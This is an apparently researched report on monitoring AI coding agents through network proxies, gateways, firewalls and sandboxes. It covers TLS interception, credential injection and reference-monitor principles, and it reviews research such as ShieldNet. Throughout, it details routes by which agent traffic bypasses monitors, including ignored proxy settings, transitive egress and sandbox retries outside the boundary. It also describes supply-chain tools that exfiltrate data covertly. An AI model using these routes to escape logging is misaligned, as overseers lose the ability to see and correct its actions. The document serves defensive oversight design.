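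Zuplo's *Audit Every Tool Call Your Agents Make to MCP Servers* (2026) describes one such gateway, which the company sells. The gateway logs each call's tool name, upstream server, authenticated caller and outcome. If an agent calls a tool that an administrator has blocked, the gateway logs a "denied" entry with the caller's identity, even though the call never reaches the server. Zuplo leaves request bodies out of its logs to avoid storing secrets, so an investigator could learn who called a tool named `create_refund` and whether the call succeeded, but not the amount refunded.

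The four arrangements cover different parts of the example:

| Arrangement | Traffic it receives | Events in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit forward proxy | Requests from programs that follow the proxy setting | 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9, if every program follows it |
| Sidecar with redirection | Connections from the workload that match the kernel rules | 1, 4, 5, 8 and 9 |
| Model gateway | Calls to the model | 1 |
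| MCP gateway | Calls to tool servers over HTTP | None, unless the harness opens the pull request (9) through such a server |

A company can use several at once. For example, a sidecar could record every outgoing connection while a model gateway stores the prompts.

### One request under three settings

In event 9, the harness opens the pull request by sending an encrypted POST to the code host. The invented log entries below show what a proxy or firewall could record under each of three settings.

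A device that only counts traffic produces a flow record:

```
start=2026-10-05T09:21:37.402Z  end=2026-10-05T09:21:38.115Z
proto=tcp  src=10.0.4.17:51844  dst=203.0.113.20:443
bytes_out=2310  bytes_in=6874
```

This record shows that the machine exchanged about nine kilobytes with one address in 0.7 seconds, on the usual HTTPS port. Many sites can share an address, so the record may not be enough to identify the code host.

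A proxy that opens a tunnel can add the name of the host:

```
2026-10-05T09:21:37.402Z  client=10.0.4.17:51844
CONNECT api.codehost.example:443  status=200
bytes_out=2310  bytes_in=6874  duration_ms=713
```

The proxy gets the site's name from the client's CONNECT request. That request may contain a numeric address instead of a name, and a sidecar that receives redirected connections gets no CONNECT request. In both cases, the proxy or sidecar can usually read the name from the Server Name Indication field at the start of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up the encryption. The client names the site there so that the server can choose the right certificate.

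With full TLS interception, the proxy decrypts the request and can record all of it:

```
2026-10-05T09:21:37.519Z  client=10.0.4.17:51844
POST https://api.codehost.example/repos/acme/billing/pulls
status=201  duration_ms=571

request headers   content-type: application/json
                  user-agent: example-agent/2.3
                  authorization: [removed from log]
request body      {"title": "Update example-lib to 2.4.1",
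                   "head": "update-example-lib", "base": "main"}
response body     {"number": 418, "state": "open"}
```

Only this entry shows that the agent opened a pull request rather than, for example, deleting a branch or reading a private file. Decryption makes the request readable, but some things stay hidden.

To get this far, the proxy has to act as the code host towards the harness and as the harness towards the code host. mitmproxy describes the sequence:

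1. The harness asks for a tunnel to the code host, and the proxy replies as if it had opened one.
2. The harness begins a TLS handshake and names the host it wants.
3. The proxy pauses that handshake, makes its own TLS connection to the code host and reads the host's certificate.
4. The proxy generates a certificate for the same host names, signs it and completes the handshake with the harness.
5. The harness sends the POST. The proxy decrypts it, can record or change it, and sends it on over its own connection to the code host.

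With transparent redirection, the sequence begins at the handshake, because the harness has not asked for a tunnel.

### Installing the certificate

Step 4 normally fails. A certificate ties a site's name to its encryption key, and a client accepts one only if a certificate authority on its trusted list has signed it. This check is designed to stop strangers from intercepting traffic as the proxy does here, so someone must first add the proxy's own certificate authority to the client's list.

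On a personal device, the user can install the proxy's certificate by hand from a page that the proxy serves, as mitmproxy's *Getting Started* explains. Agent platforms can install it when they create the environment. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a system that generates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and places its certificate inside. Sandboxes trust that authority by default, but for ordinary Cloudflare containers this is opt-in.

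Installing the proxy's certificate authority once may not be enough, because programs on the same machine can keep separate lists of trusted authorities. Claude Code trusts both the operating system's list and a Mozilla list that comes with the program. But if a developer installed it through npm, it runs on a program called Node, and with versions older than 22.15 it can't read the operating system's list. According to Anthropic, it then rejects the proxy's certificates until someone names the extra authority in the variable `NODE_EXTRA_CA_CERTS`. The package manager and the version-control program may also need their own settings. Some programs "pin" a certificate, accepting only particular certificates or keys regardless of the machine's list.

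When a client rejects the proxy's certificate, the request fails and the developer sees a connection error. An administrator can get the program working again by exempting that destination from decryption, but the proxy then records only the tunnel entry.

### Credential injection

The code host won't accept a pull request without proof of permission, usually a secret token in a header. If the token is in the agent's environment, commands the agent runs may be able to read it. Credential injection keeps the token in the proxy instead, which adds it to each outgoing request.

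In April 2026, Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* introduced outbound Workers, small programs that handle requests leaving a sandbox. The harness sends its POST without a token, and the Worker assigned to the code host adds a header with the token and forwards the request. Adding a header to an HTTPS request requires decrypting it, so Cloudflare released token injection and HTTPS interception together. Alibaba Cloud's *Configure credential injection for Agent Sandbox egress traffic* describes a similar approach in which the sandbox holds only placeholder credentials. The gateway replaces them with the real ones and recalculates the signatures for services that require signed requests.

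Injection also gives the agent a reason to use the proxy. An agent loses nothing by bypassing an ordinary proxy, but when the proxy injects the token, a POST that bypasses it arrives without one and the code host refuses it. This works whatever the model is trying to do, but only for requests that need the secret. It covers events 8 and 9, provided the push in event 8 uses HTTPS. The install script in event 5 contacts a host that requires no token from the employer, so injection doesn't keep that connection from bypassing the proxy.

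Rules about destinations can block event 5 once the connection reaches the proxy. Cloudflare lets a developer allow only the package registry and the code host while the agent installs packages, then block all web requests. Such a rule would refuse the script's connection to the second host, and the proxy could log the attempt, whereas an SDK in the harness could do neither. The developer still has to decide what to log. One of Cloudflare's samples allows requests that read data and refuses the rest, but logs only the refusals. To see the requests that went through, the overseer would have to rely on the platform's general request log.

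Attribution also improves when only the proxy holds the token, because every request made with it should then have passed through the proxy. If the agent held the token, anyone who copied it could use it from anywhere, and the code host's log would show the same account. A Worker can also choose the token by the sandbox's ID, which gives each sandbox its own credential in the code host's log. Cloudflare's platform supplies this ID, so the log doesn't rely on the agent to identify itself. Chalk's *Workload Identity Federation* describes an MCP server gateway whose audit log also ties each call to the workload that made it.

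These benefits depend on how the administrator sets up the credentials. If every sandbox shares one token, the code host can't tell the agents apart, although the proxy still can. Even separate tokens identify only the sandbox, so an overseer needs the harness log to find the sub-agent or tool call inside it. Injecting a token also doesn't limit what the agent does with its access. The proxy will add the token to a request that deletes a branch just as it does to a request that opens a pull request, unless a rule blocks the request.

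### The costs of interception

A proxy adds an extra hop to every request, and interception adds a second TLS handshake to each new connection. Cloudflare runs its Workers on the same machine as the sandbox and calls the added delay "extremely minimal", but gives no measurement. A coding agent often waits several seconds for a model's response, so a few milliseconds per request would hardly matter.

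Buffering can cause much longer delays. Model providers send a response in pieces as the model generates it. Anthropic says Claude Code stalls if a gateway holds these pieces until the response is complete. During a long pause, the connection may carry only small signals that keep it open, and Claude Code can abandon the request if a gateway removes them. The Model Context Protocol uses a header to tell proxies not to buffer.

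Proxies can also break clients by altering requests. Zuplo warns that stripping unrecognised headers will break MCP clients that follow the July revision, because servers must reject requests without the required headers. Claude Code pairs some headers with fields in the body, and a gateway that removes one but keeps the other causes errors. Anthropic therefore tells gateway operators to inspect requests without modifying them. This makes it risky to remove passwords from prompts before they reach the provider, but the gateway can still remove them from its own log.

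A change is harder to notice if the gateway removes both the header and its matching field, because the feature then turns off without an error. Claude Code also changes some of its own defaults when it sends model calls to a custom address, including one for how it streams tool calls. These changes partly support Wang and colleagues' objection that proxies may alter the behaviour they record. However, the changes that Anthropic documents are mostly technical, and a company that always runs its agents behind the gateway is recording their normal behaviour.

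The most serious drawback is weaker security. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) showed that a web server can detect interception when the browser named in a request doesn't match the way the TLS connection behaves. According to *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, a summary by co-author Bursztein, the study found that interception affected between 4% and 10% of encrypted web traffic and that the products responsible usually weakened the encryption. Some manufacturers had made serious mistakes in their own TLS code, while others shipped libraries that were years out of date.

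That research examined antivirus programs and network appliances from nearly a decade ago, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a sidecar built in 2026. The underlying risk remains, because once a proxy intercepts a connection, the client checks only the proxy's certificate and relies on the proxy to check the real server's. If the proxy does this badly, the client can't detect it.

The proxy also becomes a valuable target because it handles prompts, source code and customer data in readable form, and with injection it can access the tokens too. Anyone who steals the private key of its certificate authority can impersonate any site to clients that trust that authority. Cloudflare limits the damage by giving each sandbox its own key, which never leaves the sidecar process. Lens' *Credential Bindings* describes a similar design that keeps the authority in memory and destroys it when the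 sandbox exits. A stolen key is then useful against only one sandbox. Neither measure protects the log if an intruder takes over the proxy. The intruder could change a request after the agent sent it and record the changed version as the agent's own.

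## When can an agent's traffic go around the proxy?

If the agent's environment allows connections that bypass the proxy, a program may make one accidentally or deliberately, and the proxy's log will not show it. Uninstrumented code leaves the same kind of gap in an SDK's record. Moving from an SDK to a proxy therefore changes what writes the record but does not by itself make the record complete.

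### Voluntary and enforced monitoring

Monitoring is voluntary if an action can succeed without passing through the monitor, and enforced if such an action fails. An SDK can be either, and so can a proxy:

| | Voluntary: an unmonitored action can succeed | Enforced: an unmonitored action fails |
|---|---|---|
| The harness writes the record | An SDK in the agent's own process | A harness outside the sandbox that executes every tool call |
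| A proxy writes the record | A proxy set by an environment variable | A proxy that is the only route out of a network that otherwise refuses traffic |

A program that ignores the proxy environment variable connects directly, and its requests still succeed. A model gateway chosen by its base address can be bypassed in the same way. A managed setting can make Claude Code use the gateway, but a script on the same machine with its own key for the model provider can still call the provider directly.

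A harness outside the sandbox enforces its logging if the code that executes tool calls also logs them. A proxy can likewise enforce logging of network traffic if firewall rules block every outgoing connection except the proxy's own. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes a firewall for agents in automated build pipelines, has this aim. GitHub accepts that agents will try to reach the network and tries only to make unauthorised attempts fail.

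A small change can turn a voluntary proxy into an enforced one. Claude Code has an optional sandbox for shell commands, which also uses environment variables to direct programs to a proxy. On Linux, however, the sandbox runs each command in its own network namespace, which is a network environment that the kernel sets up for a group of processes. This namespace has no connection to the machine's network. On macOS, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Programs that follow the variables, such as npm, can connect to hosts on the approved list. Most database drivers ignore the variables, so they can't connect even to an approved host. Without the sandbox, the same drivers would connect directly and leave no entry in the proxy's log.

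### The reference monitor

Computer scientists set out the conditions for enforced monitoring more than fifty years ago. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could safely share a computer. The main threat was a user with legitimate access who wrote programs to get at other people's data. An agent that can run code is in much the same position. Anderson's panel recommended building systems around a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that does the checking has to meet three requirements:

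- It is always invoked, so no program can skip the check.
- It is protected from tampering, because a check that a user can alter is worthless.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and is always invoked.

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), called a similar principle complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized.

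Anderson gave the HIS 635, a Honeywell computer, as an example of failure. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it suspended this check for most of the operating system, even when the operating system was acting on a user's behalf. The operating system therefore became part of the mechanism people had to verify, and at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, it was far too large for that.

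A reference monitor decides whether to allow an access. An overseer may want only a record, but the record is complete only if every access goes through the monitor. Even a company that doesn't want to block any website must therefore refuse connections that bypass its proxy, because otherwise it can't tell whether its log is complete.

The four designs compare with Anderson's requirements as follows:

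| Design | Always invoked? | Protected from tampering? | Small enough to verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDK in the agent's process | Only in instrumented code | No, because the process can change entries before export | No, because any code in the process may affect the record |
| Harness outside the sandbox | Yes for the tool calls it executes, but not for what a shell command does next | Yes, if the sandbox can't reach the harness's code, settings or credentials | Unlikely for a full harness, but possible for a small program that only executes and logs calls |
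| Proxy set by environment variable | No | The proxy may be, but the variable is in the client's environment | The proxy may be, but someone would have to check every client too |
| Proxy as the only route | Yes for traffic leaving the network | Yes, if the agent can't change the proxy or the firewall rules | The firewall rules may be, but a proxy that decrypts and parses traffic is much larger |

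For network traffic, a proxy that is the only route comes closest to meeting all three. Whether it sees all the traffic depends mainly on a few firewall rules, which one person can read in an afternoon. A bug in the proxy's parsing code might garble a log entry or let a forbidden request through, but it would not usually let traffic go around the proxy. A more serious risk is a bug that lets an intruder take over the proxy, because the intruder would then control both the route and the log.

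### Limits that the makers document

The kernel rules that redirect connections to Istio's sidecar catch ordinary programs, but an attacker may be able to bypass them. Sidecars can forward outgoing traffic to Istio's egress gateway, a shared proxy at the edge of a group of services, but Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio "cannot securely enforce" use of the gateway. An attacker who bypasses the sidecar can reach outside services directly, without Istio's control or monitoring. Istio relies on the administrator or cloud provider to block this direct route, for example with a firewall that rejects all outgoing traffic except the gateway's.

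Traffic can also bypass the gateway because of ordinary configuration. In Istio's first worked example, the rules send unencrypted web requests to a site through the gateway, but HTTPS requests go directly to the site. By default, the sidecar also passes on requests to services that Istio doesn't recognise. Microsoft Azure's *Deploy egress gateways for Istio service mesh add-on for Azure Kubernetes Service* advises administrators to block these requests instead.

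On Kubernetes, an administrator can close the direct route with a network policy, which lists the connections that a pod may make. (A pod is a group of containers that share a network address.) Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, written for version 1.36, describes several ways in which such a policy can protect less than its author expects:

- An administrator can create a policy on a cluster whose network plugin doesn't support it, and the policy then has no effect.
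- Pods can make any outgoing connection until a policy applies to them. Policies can only add permissions to each other, so one team's broad rule can undo another team's narrow one.
- A pod that starts before the plugin has processed a new policy may run unprotected for a while, and the Kubernetes API does not show when processing is complete.
- Kubernetes does not define how policies affect pods that use the host machine's own network address. Most plugins treat their traffic as the machine's.
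- Every pod can reach the machine it runs on, whatever the policy.

Network policies also can't log the connections they accept or block. A refused direct connection never reaches the proxy, so an attempt to go around the proxy may fail without leaving an entry anywhere, even though an overseer would probably want to know about it. To record such attempts, the operator needs other software, such as a component of the operating system.

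GitHub's firewall for its Copilot cloud agent does better on this point. When it blocks a request, Copilot adds a warning to the pull request with the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. In the example, a warning about event 5 would give the second host and the command, so an investigator wouldn't have to match two logs.

But GitHub applies this firewall only to processes that the agent starts through its Bash tool, inside the GitHub Actions environment. The firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps that prepare the environment. If the project installed its packages during setup, the script in event 5 could contact the second host without triggering a warning. By default, a repository's administrators can also add addresses to the approved list or turn the firewall off. GitHub acknowledges that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall and warns users not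 to consider it a comprehensive security solution.

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default and has a similar scope. It covers shell commands and the processes they start, while the harness's own file and web tools, local MCP servers and hooks run outside it. In the example, it would contain the package installation and the push (events 4 to 6 and 8), but not the harness's calls to the model and the code host (events 1 and 9).

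Two defaults can also let a shell command run unsandboxed. If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code runs commands without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before this retry unless a rule already allows the command. The model chooses whether to request the retry, so its behaviour matters here, though it normally doesn't for logging. Administrators can turn off both defaults by setting `failIfUnavailable` to true and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false.

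The sandbox's proxy allows or refuses a connection based on the host name the client supplies, normally without decrypting the traffic. Anthropic warns that this may let code in the sandbox reach unapproved hosts, and calls the sandbox "not a complete isolation boundary". An operator can replace this proxy with one that decrypts and logs the traffic, but Claude Code's domain rules don't apply to traffic sent to the replacement, so it must also do the filtering.

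For wider coverage, an operator can run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine. Anthropic explains that this also restricts the file tools, MCP servers and hooks. However, it leaves the harness log less protected, because the harness and the agent's shell commands then share a boundary. Running the sandbox inside the container would separate them again, but some containers support only a weaker form of it.

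### The case against cooperation

Pipelock is an open-source proxy for agents, built on the view that monitoring should not depend on the software being monitored. According to Help Net Security's *Pipelock*, the agent's process holds API keys and other secrets but has no direct network access. Its traffic goes through the proxy, which holds no secrets. The proxy scans what the agent sends for 48 patterns of credentials, such as API keys and account numbers. The proxy blocks the request if a scan times out or it can't read the content.

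Credential injection leaves no token in the agent's environment to steal, whereas Pipelock has to detect a stolen token in outgoing traffic. Pipelock's advantage is that an intruder who breaks into the proxy finds no store of tokens, although credentials still pass through it in any traffic it decrypts.

Joshua Waldrep, Pipelock's developer, told Help Net Security, "Most agent-security tools still need the agent to cooperate." He meant SDKs and wrappers, which work only while the agent keeps calling them. He argues that an agent steered by an attacker's malicious instructions can skip the controls meant to watch it. His *Webhook vs Egress* extends the argument to platforms that consult an outside policy service before each action. The service can judge only the actions the platform submits, and some platforms let an action go ahead if the service doesn't answer in time.

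Waldrep's argument is too broad because it treats the model and its harness as a single thing. A manipulated model can't skip logging code in a harness it has no access to, and Waldrep accepts that a managed platform can enforce its own checks on actions that stay inside it. His argument is stronger for coding agents, whose shell commands can send traffic that the harness never handles.

Waldrep also concedes that a proxy like his "is not actually inline" if the agent can reach the network without it. Pipelock does not block the direct route itself, so the operator has to do that with firewall rules, an isolated container network or a Kubernetes policy. Whether an agent can bypass Pipelock therefore depends on how the operator has set up the network on each machine.

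### Transitive egress

Even when the proxy is the only direct exit, the agent may be able to reach outside systems through an approved internal service that has its own connection. This is called transitive egress. The agent sends the service a permitted request, and the service contacts the outside system from its own address with its own credentials.

Many such services exist for good reasons. A company's package mirror, for example, may download a package from the public registry when it has no copy, and a build server may fetch whatever a build needs. Event 2, the web search on the model provider's servers, works similarly.

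In these cases the proxy accurately records the agent's request to the service, but not the outside connection the service then makes. Any record of that connection will be in the service's log, often under the service's own name, so an investigator has to work out which agent caused it. On Kubernetes, the proxy may not record the agent's request either, because network policies can't force traffic between internal services through a common gateway.

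Transitive egress can also happen within one computer. On macOS, a setting lets Claude Code's sandboxed commands connect to other programs on the same machine. Anthropic warns that a local service that requires no login, such as a debugger, could then act outside the sandbox on a command's behalf.

Under Anderson's rule, programs that a system exempts from its checks become part of the security apparatus, so they too must be protected from tampering and small enough to verify. By this standard, every approved service that can reach the internet is part of the agent's boundary. A build server would rarely be small enough to verify, but an operator can restrict which sites it contacts and have it log which agent made each request. The operator can also list what every approved service can reach, which may be far more than the proxy's list allows.

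### Checks an operator can run

Istio documents a test that operators can adapt. The tester starts a client without a sidecar and requests a page from an outside site. The request succeeds because nothing yet blocks direct connections. The tester then applies a network policy that permits only name lookups and traffic to Istio's own components, including the gateway, and the same request times out. Finally, the tester adds a sidecar that forwards traffic to the gateway. The same request then succeeds and appears in the gateway's log. The first request is a control, since without it the timeout could mean that the site was down.

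Istio's test confirms that the direct route is closed, but does not check whether anything logged the refusal. An operator who intends to use the proxy's log as evidence should test more:

1. Make the direct request from the agent's own shell tool. A command that a person types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so it would test the wrong environment.
2. Repeat the request from everything else that runs code for the agent, such as MCP servers, hooks and setup steps. Repeat it also in a new environment at the moment it starts, before a network policy may have taken effect.
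3. Find each refusal in a log. Test both a request through the proxy to a forbidden host and a direct connection. The proxy can log only the request it received, so the entry for the direct connection has to come from the firewall or the operating system.
4. Stop the proxy while the agent is working. All of the agent's outside requests should fail. If one succeeds, there is another route, or some component lets traffic through when the monitor is unavailable.
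5. Try to change the proxy's settings, the firewall rules and the stored log from the agent's account. Every attempt should fail.
6. Ask each approved internal service for something from a site that the agent may not contact. If it arrives, check which log contains the outside connection and whether the entry identifies the agent.

These tests can find an open route but can't prove that none exists. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", which tried to break into computers to find flaws. If a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown. Test results also go out of date, because a new MCP server, a longer list of approved sites or a software update can open a new route. Operators should therefore repeat the tests after each such change and keep the dated results with the logs, so that an investigator can see when someone last tested for open routes.

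## What does network traffic reveal about an agent, and what stays hidden?

Suppose the employer in the example has closed every route out of the machine except one proxy, and every program on the machine trusts the proxy's certificate. The proxy can then decrypt and store all the web traffic that leaves the machine, which is about the best record a proxy can provide. The record includes the install script's connection in event 5, which the harness log misses. Neither record shows the file deletion in event 6.

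### The ten events as the proxy records them

Some events generate their own network traffic. Others appear in the proxy's record only because the harness includes them in requests to the model, which also pass through the proxy.

| | Event | Traffic of its own | What the model traffic adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call to the hosted model | Yes: the prompt and the response | This is the model traffic |
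| 2 | Web search on the provider's servers | No | Only what the provider's response includes |
| 3 | Harness reads a file | No | The tool call and the text returned to the model |
| 4 | Shell command installs a package | Yes: requests to the registry, with the package's name and version | The command and its printed output |
| 5 | Install script contacts a second host | Yes: the host, the path and the data sent | Nothing, unless the script prints it |
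| 6 | Install script deletes a file | No | Nothing, unless the script prints it |
| 7 | Shell command runs the tests | No, if the tests stay on the machine | The command and its output |
| 8 | Shell command pushes a branch | Yes, if it uses HTTPS: the branch and the uploaded changes | The command and the code host's reply, as printed |
| 9 | Harness opens the pull request | Yes: the request and the reply | The tool call and its result |
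| 10 | Agent reports that all tests passed | No | The exact message |

An investigator could find event 5 by comparing the hosts in the proxy's log with those a package update normally needs, but would need another record to identify the program that made the connection.

The deletion in event 6 sends no network traffic, so even a better proxy couldn't record it directly. But if the deleted file belonged to the project and the agent committed the change, the push in event 8 would include the deletion. The proxy's record would then contain evidence that the file was gone, but not of when or how it disappeared. Only a monitor on the machine itself could record that.

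### Tools that the provider runs

Event 2 does create network traffic, but the traffic starts at the model provider's servers and never crosses the employer's network. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes a service where this applies to every tool. The paper studies GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and tools. A GPT can browse the web, run code, generate images and call other companies' APIs, all from OpenAI's servers. A customer's proxy would record the conversation with ChatGPT but none of the agent's connections to other sites.

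The provider's response may list the searches or quote the pages it found, but that is the provider's own account of what its servers did. An employer who needs an independent record can turn off the provider's search and give the harness its own search tool, whose requests would cross the proxy. Otherwise, an investigator has to ask the provider for its logs.

### Tool calls inside the model traffic

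Decrypted model traffic includes tool calls and their results, so a gateway that stores it has much the same content as a harness log with content recording switched on, but in a place the agent can't reach. The stored traffic can therefore show which actions the model attempted, including local ones such as reading a file.

A gateway can show an agent's tool decisions if it stores the decrypted messages, but not if it stores only token counts, costs and delays. Fiddler AI's *Internal Coding Agent Monitoring* claims that a gateway can't observe these decisions at all, but Fiddler AI sells a product that combines gateway and harness records, so it has a reason to stress what each lacks. The paper's point about causes is stronger. A gateway might log a malicious instruction in a tool's output and then a harmful request, but the log wouldn't prove that the instruction led to the request.

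Wong and Chen's warning that a logged command may never have run applies here too, since the harness might block the command or the developer might not approve it. A result in the next request is stronger evidence that the command ran, but the gateway holds only a protected copy of what the harness wrote, not a second observation. In event 9, by contrast, the proxy recorded both the request to the code host and the reply, which together are direct evidence that the pull request exists.

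### ShieldNet

A tool can return a correct result while also doing something unrelated. *ShieldNet* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) prints the traffic from such a case. A user asks an agent for the current time in Kolkata, and the model calls a tool named `get_current_time`. About 16 seconds later, the harness returns the correct time to the model. In between, the tool's code exchanges dozens of messages with a device on the internal network to copy the device's configuration.

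The tool's name, description, inputs and outputs all look normal, because the attacker has changed only the code behind them. This is a supply-chain attack, in which the harm comes from a component the user trusted and installed. An ordinary web proxy would have recorded only the two model calls, since the messages to the device used a different protocol and never left the internal network. ShieldNet, published in April, therefore combines a decrypting proxy with packet capture, which copies everything that crosses the machine's network interface.

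For each tool call, ShieldNet works as follows:

1. The proxy decrypts web traffic while the packet capture runs. The researchers block one type of web connection that the proxy can't intercept, so that programs fall back on a type it can.
2. A parser turns the packets into a list of events in time order, such as name lookups, handshakes, pings and database connections. Each event has a time, a type, two endpoints and a few details.
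3. The parser inserts the decrypted requests and replies as extra events. It does not replace the packet events with them, because several packets may match one request and it might remove the wrong one.
4. A small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reads the list and outputs either "benign" or the name of an attack technique.

For event 5, the list might contain these invented lines:

```
09:14:06  DNS_Q      10.0.4.17 -> 10.0.0.2          qname=stats.second-host.example
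09:14:06  TLS_CH     10.0.4.17 -> 198.51.100.8:443
09:14:06  HTTP_REQ   10.0.4.17 -> 198.51.100.8:443  POST /collect
09:14:07  HTTP_RESP  198.51.100.8:443 -> 10.0.4.17  status=200
```

To test the detector, Yuan and colleagues collected real MCP servers and had a coding agent insert attack scripts into their tools' code. The scripts covered 29 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Another agent then used the tools for ordinary tasks. The test set has nearly 20,000 combinations of server, tool and technique, including unmodified tools. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 6,000 separate examples.

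The table gives the results for whole tools. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most attacks and most of its alarms are correct.

| Detector | What it examines | Benign tools flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three MCP scanners | The tool before it runs | 0.9% to 12.4% | 0.03 to 0.17 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | The tool's inputs and outputs | 2.2% and 1.3% | 0.05 and 0.03 |
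| Suricata, an intrusion detector | Network traffic | 0% | 0.06 |
| Safe-NID, an intrusion detector | Network traffic | 100% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 | ShieldNet's event list | 34.4% and 26.7% | 0.91 and 0.84 |
| Qwen3-0.6B without training | ShieldNet's event list | 94.2% | 0.88 |
| ShieldNet | The same event list | 2.2% | 0.998 |

The detectors that read only inputs and outputs missed almost every attack, which supports watching what a tool does rather than what it returns. When Yuan and colleagues scored each traffic capture separately, ShieldNet flagged 0.8% of the benign ones and reached an F1 of 0.995. On techniques left out of its training, its F1 scores were between 0.95 and 0.98. It made a normal interaction take about 21% longer.

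The F1 scores are misleadingly high. Safe-NID scored 0.97 even though it flagged every benign tool. If it also flagged every malicious one, about 95% of the test cases must have been malicious. In a real company, nearly all tool calls would be benign. If ten calls in 10,000 were malicious and ShieldNet's 0.8% false-positive rate held, it would raise about 80 false alarms and at most ten real ones. Staff might be able to check all 90, but an alarm alone would be weak evidence that a tool was malicious.

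The test may also have been too easy. Each attack script sent a signal such as a ping so that the researchers could confirm it had run. The Kolkata trace includes pings, and the detector may have learned to treat them as a sign of attack. It can't have relied on pings alone, because it also named the specific technique with high accuracy, but a test without them would be more convincing. The researchers also kept only attacks with a recognisable pattern in network traffic. They acknowledge that ShieldNet can't detect purely local actions such as file deletion. It would therefore miss event 6.

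It might even miss event 5. ShieldNet discards traffic it treats as unrelated to the tool, including package-manager updates, and such a filter could remove the script's connection before the detector processes it. The example also involves a shell, whose commands could legitimately contact almost anything, unlike a narrow tool such as a clock, which doesn't need to contact a network device.

### Traffic matrices

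ShieldNet examines one tool call at a time. When a company runs many agents, it may also want to know which of them communicate with each other. Tsoukatos, Jananthan and Kepner (2026), in *Agentic Network Traffic Monitoring*, record this in a traffic matrix, a table with a row for each sender and a column for each recipient. Each entry is a complex number:

A(i, j) = v + u√−1

Here *v* is the number of messages from agent *i* that reached agent *j*, and *u* is the number that failed. An entry of 40 + 3√−1 means forty messages arrived and three did not. One matrix records the original sender and final recipient of each message, and another records every hop, so an overseer can tell when one agent passed on a message for another.

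The researchers tried this on simulated agents that explore a grid of walls and open spaces. An orchestrator, the agent in charge, stays in one corner and sends subagents to unexplored squares. In the runs they report, the agents follow simple rules. The orchestrator picks the nearest unexplored square, and each subagent plans a route from what it has already seen.

In the basic version, the subagents communicate only with the orchestrator, so every entry in the message matrix outside the orchestrator's row and column is zero. A message between two subagents would therefore be easy to spot. When the researchers limited the communication range to 20 squares, subagents had to relay each other's messages, which changed the matrix of hops but not the shape of the matrix of final recipients. In a third version, two subagents commanded the other three, and the matrix showed this chain of command.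 With a range of only 5 squares, many messages failed.

These runs show that the matrices can represent how a group of agents is organised. Tsoukatos and colleagues report no test in which an agent broke the expected pattern and no rate of false alarms, so the runs don't establish that an overseer could catch a misbehaving agent this way. The simulation also captured every message, because its agents could communicate only through a function that logged them. Real sub-agents often run inside the same process as their parent and exchange messages without using the network, which would leave their entries in the matrices empty. A real coding agent also has no fixed list of proper contacts, so an unusual entry would often be harmless.

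Counting failed messages is still a useful idea for real systems, whose logs may omit refused connections.

### What remains readable without decryption

Without decryption, a monitor can still record the destination address, the amount of data, the timing and often the site's name, which it gets from the TLS handshake or from the lookup that turns the name into an address. *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026), which became a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force in March, defines a way to hide the name in the handshake. The client encrypts an opening message containing the real name, using a public key that the hosting provider has published, and places it inside an outer message that contains harmless values. An observer can tell which provider the client is contacting, but not which of the provider's sites.

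If the code host and the second host in event 5 both used this method behind the same provider, a firewall that read names from handshakes might log the two connections identically, though only one was approved. The method works only if the client supports it and the site has set it up. Rescorla and colleagues also warn that an unencrypted name lookup or a visible address may still reveal the site. An employer can therefore route agents' lookups through a company name server and log each one. With an explicit proxy, the client's CONNECT request normally names the host anyway. The method therefore hides the most from passive monitors and sidecars that depend on the handshake.

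*On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) explains that when many sites share an address and the name is hidden, an observer has to guess the site from the sizes and timing of packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such guesses can reveal about language models. The researchers recorded 60,000 exchanges with ten models and 2,838 runs in which small teams of agents worked on a task. Their classifier received only the size, direction and time of each packet, without addresses or message content.

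This works because models send their responses in pieces, and the size and pace of the pieces differ between models and between kinds of text. The classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, against 10% for guessing. From responses alone, it placed unfamiliar prompts into one of six categories, such as code generation or summarising, with 67% accuracy, against 17% for guessing. It also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. With traffic from just one agent in the team, accuracy was 66.5% or 78%, depending on how the team coordinated.

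Those figures are probably close to the best case. The classifier always chose from a fixed list that included the right answer, and all the agent teams used one small model on the researchers' own server. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained it on teams organised one way and tested it on teams organised another, accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. But results from a commercial service are also fairly strong. Zhang and colleagues tried to recognise 50 GPTs from encrypted traffic and reached an F1 of 0.866, and the median score stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that were not in the classifier's training data.

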